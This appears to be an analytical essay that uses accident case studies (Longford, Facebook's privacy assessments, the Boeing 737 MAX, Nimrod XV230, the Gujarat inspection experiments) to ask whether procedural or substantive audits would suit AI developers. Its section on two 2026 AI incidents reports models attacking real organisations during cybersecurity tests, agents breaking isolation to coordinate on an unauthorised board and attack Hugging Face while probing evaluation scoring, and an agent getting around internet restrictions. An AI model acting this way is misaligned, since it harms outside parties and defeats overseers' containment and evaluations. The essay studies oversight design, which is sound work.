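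The most important omission was a hazard and operability study, in which specialists go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if conditions departed from the design. Their prompts include "no flow", "low temperatures" and "high level", all of which occurred at Longford. Esso had done these studies on its two newer gas plants. It budgeted for one on the oldest plant every year from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. The Commissioners thought it "inconceivable" that the study would not have revealed factors that contributed to the accident.

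Accounts differ on whether Esso broke a rule by omitting the study. In the *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, the coroner wrote that Esso's procedures required such studies on all its major existing plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* also calls the study a requirement. But the Royal Commission wrote elsewhere that the system provided for studies of existing plants "should they be called for". The judge who sentenced Esso for breaking workplace safety law relied on a separate Exxon instruction that its affiliates study plants more than 20 years old, and this plant had opened in 1969.

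On either reading, an auditor of procedure could have found the missing study by comparing four years of budgets with the list of finished studies. Some of the other gaps would have been harder to find this way.

| What went wrong | What an auditor of procedure would have seen | What finding it required |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard study never took place | A planned study with no report | Comparing plans with completed work |
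| The 1994 risk assessment left out low temperatures, high levels and loss of flow | A finished assessment | Reading its scope and asking whether anyone had covered the remaining hazards |
| No new assessment took place in 1997 | No breach, because in 1996 Esso had replaced a three-year interval for this plant with a five-year one | Asking whether the new interval was safe |
| The operating manual had no instructions for a loss of oil flow | A controlled manual in the control room | Knowing which failures the manual had to cover |

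The 1994 assessment is the most instructive of these. It left out hazards from the process itself because the hazard study planned for 1995 was expected to cover them. This was sensible if the study went ahead, but it did not, and nobody revisited the assessment. An auditor could have marked the assessment as done and the study as delayed without noticing that nobody had examined the main danger.

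Longford is weaker evidence against checking procedure than it first appears. The Commissioners criticised the external team for not noticing where the company had failed to follow its own guidelines, which an auditor of procedure is supposed to find. More careful work within the same remit would probably have helped. But Esso had changed the rule on the schedule of risk assessments, so only someone willing to question the rule could have objected to the shortened schedule.

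Another warning came too late for the assessors to consider. On August 28, 1998, the plant lost its oil flow in a similar way, but less cold liquid was running through it and staff shut it down safely. Esso's manual told employees to report every incident, "no matter how minor". The coroner noted that nobody reported the August incident, because managers and staff thought the rule covered only injuries and damage. An annual auditor would not have arrived in time to correct their reading of the rule.

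### Why safety auditors miss hazards

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked for patterns in 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the investigators' claims about what could have happened if an audit had gone better. From these they identified nine ways audits fail and sorted them into four groups.

One group covers auditors who misjudge how serious a threat is. Another covers known problems that get worse because nobody acts in time. At Longford, for example, the 1994 risk assessment had noted that the plant lacked valves to cut off its own fuel in a fire, and Esso appears to have done nothing about it. The third group covers confusion about an audit's purpose and scope. In the last group, auditors overlook critical hazards, concentrate on paperwork instead of operations, or "fail silently", as the external team at Longford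 did, by praising a company's performance while missing a threat to it.

Only some of these problems come from a narrow remit. An auditor who judges adequacy is more likely to ask which hazards are critical, and so to avoid the mistakes in the last group. But a company can ignore a finding about substance as easily as one about procedure. A wider audit would not have made Esso install the valves, since someone had already identified the need for them.

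In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae also examined the corrective actions companies took after ordinary safety audits. They concluded that these actions dealt largely with paperwork and did little about serious hazards. This evidence is useful because it does not start from accidents. However, correcting a document can matter. At Longford, adding a page to the operating manual on what to do when the oil stopped might have saved two lives.

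The study of accident reports by Hutchinson and colleagues has a different weakness, because it relies on investigators who already knew the outcome when they judged what an auditor "could have" noticed. The study can show what investigators think a good audit would do, but its sample of 44 accidents can't be used to estimate how often audits fail.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The next case, Facebook, looks more like an AI audit because the company was a technology developer and outsiders could not see how its systems worked. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

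Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its controls. PwC concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017 the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

In December 2015, during the period PwC was assessing, Facebook learned of a serious breach of its rules. A researcher had built a personality quiz that collected data from the people who took it and from their Facebook friends, and he had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Most of the collection had taken place before that period. The public learned the full story from newspapers in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that the app might have affected up to 87 million people.

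The FTC's order required PwC to go beyond procedure and explain why Facebook's controls were appropriate for the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. But PwC examined controls that Facebook's management had described in a written assertion. Gray (2018) criticised this approach in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, because it lets a company shape the standard an assessor applies. Platforms' auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act later worked in much the same way.

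In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over allegations that it had violated the 2012 order. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook had let apps collect data from users' friends despite telling users they could restrict who saw it, and that it had enforced its rules for developers inconsistently. Checking that Facebook had a policy on app developers would not have revealed the first problem, but an assessor might have discovered it by testing whether a few users' privacy settings limited the data an outside app received.

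The FTC responded mainly by changing how assessors gather evidence and who controls their appointment. Under the new order, assessors must gather facts, sample and test for themselves, and cannot rely primarily on what managers tell them. An independent committee of directors must approve the assessor, and Facebook's executives cannot remove one on their own. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This suggests that an assessor who has to look for evidence finds more than one who starts from the company's account, though the comparison is imperfect because the programme had also changed by then.

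### An aircraft that complied with the rules

Boeing's 737 MAX is the case people most often cite to show that compliance does not guarantee safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017 after concluding that its design met federal safety rules. Boeing employees did some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

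In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single external sensor, which gave wrong readings. Boeing had judged that a mistaken activation would not be catastrophic in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) investigated how the aircraft was certified. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification complied with the rules. The committee treated this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, because two planes of a compliant model had crashed in less than five months.

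Boeing's safety analysis used the standard assumption that a pilot would respond within four seconds. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result catastrophic, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA. An auditor checking procedure could have confirmed that the analysis used the accepted figure and missed the evidence that it was wrong. A reviewer of substance might have asked whether anyone had tested the figure, but would still have depended on Boeing to answer honestly.

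Certification also required the FAA's engineers to use technical judgement, not just check paperwork, but they did not know enough about MCAS to judge it well. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible did not understand how much it had changed. This risk is familiar to AI developers, whose models can also change between a test and a release.

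Boeing also breached procedure in a way that an ordinary check could have caught. A warning that tells pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagree was supposed to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it did not work on most of them. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers until after the first crash. "Compliant but unsafe" therefore fairly describes how the design passed, but not everything Boeing did.

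The period between the two crashes suggests that a better judgement of risk would not have been enough. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The analysts had judged the substance and found a grave danger, but the FAA did not make the decision that their estimate seems to have called for. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, relying on a reminder to pilots about how to respond. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

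### When a judgement of adequacy fails

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft is the clearest evidence that a review of substance won't necessarily find what a procedural one misses. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel leaked onto a hot air duct.

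BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser to check the work. The people involved were supposed to judge substantive adequacy: to identify the ways the aircraft could catch fire, judge how likely each one was and decide whether the precautions were good enough.

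Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought a good safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

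The Nimrod Review traced much of the safety case's failure to an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. People who already believed it was safe saw the safety case as a document to complete. Supporters of adequacy reviews blame procedural audits for this kind of box-ticking, but here it happened in a review of substance.

The Nimrod case partly supports both sides. It shows that reviewers who are given a demanding question may still not answer it. Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted people to keep making such judgements, in safety cases that were shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would assume from the start that the aircraft was safe. A procedural check would also have helped, because a reviewer can count the hazards still marked "open" without knowing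 anything about fuel systems.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives more direct evidence on the value of inspectors' judgement. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports on work with the state's environmental regulator that covered 960 industrial plants. The researchers roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of the plants, so the regulator could not choose where the extra inspections went.

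The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did. The researchers used a mathematical model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing targets, and estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. When the regulator chose its own targets, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten visits.

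This is good evidence that inspectors know things a fixed schedule leaves out. But it concerns where they chose to look, not how well they judged what they found. The law already set the emission limits, and a plant's readings were either above or below them, so the inspectors didn't have to decide whether the limits were safe.

For AI audits, the experiment mainly supports letting experts choose which capability determinations to examine in depth. It is weaker evidence that they will judge those determinations correctly. The Gujarat regulator could draw on its own past readings and local knowledge. An AI auditor who picks targets from the developer's scores has much worse information, so some random selection is still worth keeping, even though it performed poorly in Gujarat.

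### Two AI incidents in 2026

AI developers now have their own failures to learn from. In two cases in 2026, the danger came from the tests meant to measure it.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

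An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had run its cybersecurity tests on time could have recorded a pass for each of these evaluations. Frameworks mostly deal with what a model might do after release, so an auditor working from a framework's list of controls may learn little about whether the testing itself is safe.

"Misconfigured" suggests that the staff intended a safe setup and did not get it. If Anthropic's instructions told staff to verify each setup before starting, someone either skipped the check or did it badly, and a procedural auditor could find that out from the records. If the instructions did not require a check, the staff could have followed them fully and still attacked a stranger's computers. Only an auditor who judged the instructions themselves would have found that weakness.

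The incident at OpenAI was larger. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely culprits until July 20, four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

In an outside investigation published on August 26, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

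The isolation clearly did not work as intended. An auditor who confirmed that OpenAI had a rule requiring isolation, or that an engineer had signed a form saying it was in place, would have learned very little. An auditor who tested the isolation itself could have looked for traffic between agents, and the 70,000 messages would have been hard to miss. A procedural audit can include that test, but only if it is thorough and has access to technical logs. An annual auditor would also have needed luck to catch the attack, which lasted three days.

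A reviewer judging substance might have helped earlier by questioning the evaluation plan, asking what the agents would gain by leaving the test, what would happen if many of them cooperated, and how quickly staff would notice. METR's finding about the agents' apparent aim is useful for the next plan, because a developer that guards only the answers would be protecting the wrong thing. But METR was explaining an attack that had already happened, and its report does not show that METR or anyone else would have predicted it.

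Both incidents look more like cases of poorly executed or insufficient steps than of missed deadlines or signatures. OpenAI's later experience also shows how hard it is to judge whether a fix is good enough. The company strengthened its controls in August. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. An auditor could have correctly confirmed in early September that the new controls were in place, even though they were inadequate.

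### What failures leave out

All of these cases except the Gujarat experiment and the study of corrective actions share a weakness as evidence, because people investigated them when something had gone wrong. Public inquiries usually follow accidents, so audits that found a danger in time mostly leave no public record.

Studying only the audits that preceded accidents can badly understate how well audits work. Suppose auditors visit 1,000 plants, and 100 of them have a hidden fault that carries a 10% chance of a major accident. The auditors find 70 of the faults, and the owners repair them. The other 30 faulty plants get a clean report, and on average three of them have an accident. An investigator who studied those three would find that the auditors had missed the danger every time. Without audits there would have been ten accidents on average, so the audits prevented seven.

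The same investigator could not tell which kind of audit works better, because every accident would follow a clean report even if auditors of procedure found 70 of the faults and auditors of adequacy found 85. To compare them, someone would have to know how many faults there were to begin with, or assign the two kinds of audit at random and count the accidents afterwards. Accidents are so rare that a random trial would need thousands of plants. There are too few AI developers for such a trial, so researchers would have to introduce known faults or count smaller failures instead.

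Hindsight adds to the problem. In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, Le Coze and Dupré list it among the reasons experts still disagree about whether accidents in complex systems are avoidable. A missing hazard study looks like an obvious omission once a vessel has cracked, but in early 1998 it was one of many items on a long list, in a plant that had run for almost 30 years. Le Coze and Dupré also think that current methods of assessing safety need revising to reflect what people now know about the complexity of disasters, which criticizes auditors' methods as much as their remit.

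The auditors in these cases also differed in their independence. PwC worked for the company it assessed, some of the people checking the 737 MAX were Boeing employees, and QinetiQ had an independent role but did not use it. Another experiment in Gujarat shows how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied private auditors who measured plants' pollution. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers kept the auditors' task the same but assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

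A broader remit therefore does not explain everything that a more independent auditor finds. METR's reviews of Anthropic were broader than a compliance check, but METR also had skilled staff, access to private material and a reputation for candour. An accounting firm with the same remit might have found much less if it feared losing its contract or being sued.

Finally, the older industries had firmer standards. Engineers at Longford already had an established method for finding out what happens when the flow of oil stops, and Boeing had decades of data on how pilots respond. People could check their judgments against these standards, and investigators could later show where they had gone wrong. AI auditors have much less established knowledge to rely on. They are more likely to make honest mistakes about adequacy than a gas engineer who has the right study, and it will be harder to prove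 afterwards that they should have known better. However, developers' own procedures are based on the same limited knowledge, so an auditor who only confirms that staff followed them accepts any mistakes the developers made in writing them.
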